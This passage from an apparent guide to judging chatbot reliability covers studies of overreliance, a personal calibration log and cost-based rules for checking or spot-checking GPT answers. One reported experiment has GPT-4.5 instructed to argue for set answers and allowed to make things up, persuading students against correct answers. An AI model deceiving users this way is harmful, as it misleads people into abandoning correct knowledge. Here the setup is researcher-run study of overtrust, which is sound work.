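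Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When the model was wrong, people gave the right answer 37% of the time if they had clicked and 24% if they hadn't, although people who click may already be more careful. The sources in this experiment were real and mostly accurate. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites other work in which citations raised trust even when they gave the answer little support. Links that lead straight to the evidence may work better. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), citations that opened the relevant steps of a data analysis tended to make correct claims seem more accurate and incorrect ones less so.

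Contradictions within an answer are also useful evidence that it is wrong. One reply in Kim and colleagues' experiment put the share of South Americans living in Brazil at more than two thirds, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the 12 for right answers did. People accepted 70% of the self-contradictory wrong answers, compared with 83% of the consistent ones, so most still missed or ignored the contradiction. Comparing an answer's figures with its conclusion takes only a few seconds.

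Seeing arguments for and against an answer may help people judge it a little better. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), people judged answers to difficult physics, chemistry and mathematics problems, and half of the answers were wrong. People correctly rejected 53% of the wrong answers when they saw arguments for and against, 47% when they saw only the answer, and 42% when they saw an argument in its favour (percentages calculated from the paper's results). The paper concludes that only the two-sided version improves judgement. But each group had only 25 people, each judging four wrong answers, so the six-point difference between seeing both sides and seeing only the answer could easily be due to chance.

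General warnings lower trust. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), people who read a structured explanation of the risks rated their trust in chatbots for health information at 2.73 out of 5, compared with 3.13 for those who didn't. But someone who trusts every answer less will also reject more right ones. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which three other interventions each reduced overreliance in at least some settings, but generally did not make people better at deciding when to rely on the model.

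### Learning from outcomes

People judge a model more accurately when they learn the right answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss five two-option reasoning questions with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which option to argue for and allowed it to make things up. On the first four questions, the model was always right for some students and always wrong for others. On the fifth, it argued against a correct answer that the student was about 95% sure of.

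| | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students who saw the right answer each time | 67% persuaded | 21% persuaded |
| Students who never saw it | 38% persuaded | 48% persuaded |

Students who weren't shown the right answers trusted a consistently wrong assistant at least as much as a consistently right one (the ten-point difference could be chance). In an earlier experiment, students answered questions they were unsure of and got no feedback, and the assistant persuaded about 90% of them however accurate it had been. The students trusted the assistant from the start and stopped only when they saw it fail.

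Feedback can also lead people to trust a model too much. After seeing four right answers, two thirds of the students gave up a correct answer they had been nearly certain of. A good record is a reason to expect the next answer to be right, but it does not outweigh strong evidence that the answer is wrong. Most real models are right only some of the time, so it takes far more than four answers to learn how reliable they are.

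### A personal calibration log

A user can get this feedback by keeping a log. The engineer who tested GPT on databases, networking and statistics could do it like this:

1. Choose answers by a fixed rule, such as every third technical question. If she logs only the suspicious ones, GPT will look worse than it is.
2. Read the answer and write down the chance that it is right, before checking anything. Three levels are enough: 50%, 70% and 90%.
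3. Check the answer against something outside the model, such as the manual or a test run.
4. Record the subject and whether the answer was right.

Suppose after 40 entries her log looks like this. The expected number is the sum of her estimates, so ten answers at 90% count as nine.

| Subject | Answers | Her average estimate | Expected right | Actually right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databases | 16 | 85% | 13.6 | 14 (88%) |
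| Networking | 12 | 85% | 10.2 | 7 (58%) |
| Statistics | 12 | 70% | 8.4 | 11 (92%) |
| All | 40 | 80.5% | 32.2 | 32 (80%) |

She trusts GPT too much on networking and too little on statistics, and because these mistakes cancel out, she looks almost perfectly calibrated overall. If her networking estimates were accurate, she would see seven or fewer right answers only about 2% of the time, so the overtrust is probably real. The evidence for undertrust in statistics is weaker, since she would see 11 or more right answers about 7% of the time even if her estimates there were accurate.

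She should also group the same 40 answers by her estimate.

| Her estimate | Answers | Actually right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 24 | 19 (79%) |
| 70% | 13 | 10 (77%) |
| 50% | 3 | 3 (100%) |

The answers she felt sure of were hardly more reliable than the others. Her Brier score is 0.184, worse than the 0.16 she would have scored by writing 80% for every answer. So far, her impressions of individual answers haven't helped her predict which ones are right, but knowing the subject has helped quite a lot.

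A dozen answers per subject are too few for her to replace her estimate with the observed share. Averaging the two is a reasonable compromise and gives about 72% for networking and 81% for statistics. She should move closer to the observed share as the log grows. When the provider releases a new model, she should start a new log and use the old figures only as a first guess.

### When to use, check or discard an answer

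The log gives her a probability, but whether to check also depends on what an error would cost. The rule below is this reference's own simple model, and nobody has tested it on users. It measures everything in minutes:

- p is the probability that the answer is right.
- B is the benefit of acting on a right answer.
- L is the loss from acting on a wrong one.
- c is the cost of checking.

Acting without checking is worth pB − (1−p)L on average. If the check is perfect, she uses the right answers and discards the wrong ones, so checking first is worth pB − c. Discarding the answer without checking is worth 0. The difference between the first two gives the rule:

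check when (1−p)L > c

Suppose an answer has a 90% chance of being right and would save 30 minutes if it is, and checking it takes 10 minutes. Checking it before use saves an average of 27 − 10 = 17 minutes. If a wrong answer would waste four hours, using it unchecked saves an average of only 27 − 24 = 3 minutes, so checking is better. If a wrong answer would waste only one hour, using it unchecked saves an average of 27 − 6 = 21 minutes, which is more than checking saves. The two options are equal when a wrong answer would waste 100 minutes.

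Correcting her estimates from her log can change whether she should check an answer. Suppose an error would waste 50 minutes and a check takes 10. For networking, her original estimate of 85% gives an expected loss of 7.5 minutes, so she would skip the check. The corrected 72% gives 14 minutes, so she should check. For statistics, her original 70% gives an expected loss of 15 minutes, so she would have checked, but the corrected 81% gives 9.5, which is just low enough to skip the check.

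She should discard an answer when both other options are worth less than zero. If p is only 30%, checking an answer that would save 30 minutes is worth 9 − 10 = −1 minute. Going straight to the manual or a colleague would be quicker.

She can also limit the damage from an error instead of checking the answer. If a five-minute backup cuts the time lost to a wrong command from 240 minutes to 60, using the answer unchecked saves an average of 21 − 5 = 16 minutes, nearly as much as using it after a full check.

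Rough figures are enough, because most decisions aren't close. The rule suits losses the user can recover from, such as an afternoon's work. A single error in a drug dose or the strength of a beam could kill someone, so a qualified person has to check those answers every time, however many minutes GPT saves on average.

### Checks that miss errors

Real checks miss some errors and reject some right answers. If a check catches a share s of the wrong answers and wrongly rejects a share f of the right ones, checking is worth

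p(1−f)B − (1−p)(1−s)L − c

Suppose the ten-minute check catches 80% of errors and rejects 5% of right answers. With p = 0.9, B = 30 and L = 240, using the answer after this check saves an average of 25.7 − 4.8 − 10, or about 11 minutes, compared with 17 for a perfect check and 3 for no check.

A quick, imperfect check can be most useful for deciding which answers to check thoroughly. In the earlier example, the second model disagreed with GPT on 14 of GPT's 20 wrong answers and 8 of its 80 right ones. Suppose asking the second model takes one minute, a perfect check takes ten, and B is still 30. The table shows the average value per answer.

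| Strategy | An error costs 60 minutes | An error costs 240 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Use every answer unchecked | 12 | −24 |
| Check every answer thoroughly | 14 | 14 |
| Ask a second model and check only the disagreements | 17.2 | 6.4 |

When an error wastes an hour, she does best to check only the disagreements, because that means checking 22 answers in 100 instead of all of them. When an error wastes four hours, she should check every answer, because the six mistakes that both models share would waste too much time.

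### Spot checks for large volumes

Some people use GPT for thousands of similar small tasks, such as extracting part numbers from 2,000 old invoices. Checking every invoice would take about 67 hours at two minutes each. If each wrong part number takes 30 minutes to sort out later, a full check saves time only when the error rate is above 2/30, or about 6.7%.

A random sample can show whether the error rate is above or below that threshold. Suppose the user checks 150 of the results and finds three errors. The error rate is then 2%, with a 95% interval of about 0.7% to 5.7%, so it is probably below 6.7%. Checking the other 1,850 results would take 62 hours, while leaving them unchecked would let through about 37 errors, which would take up around 18 hours. If the sample had contained 15 errors, a rate of 10%, checking everything would probably have been worthwhile.

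The errors in the sample may also have something in common. If all three came from handwritten invoices, the user can check every handwritten one and leave the rest. Those extra checks shouldn't count towards the overall error rate.

For ongoing work, the user should keep checking a small random share of the results, perhaps one in 20. A new model version or a supplier's new invoice layout can change the error rate without any visible sign. Spot checks do not suit tasks where a single rare error would be a disaster.
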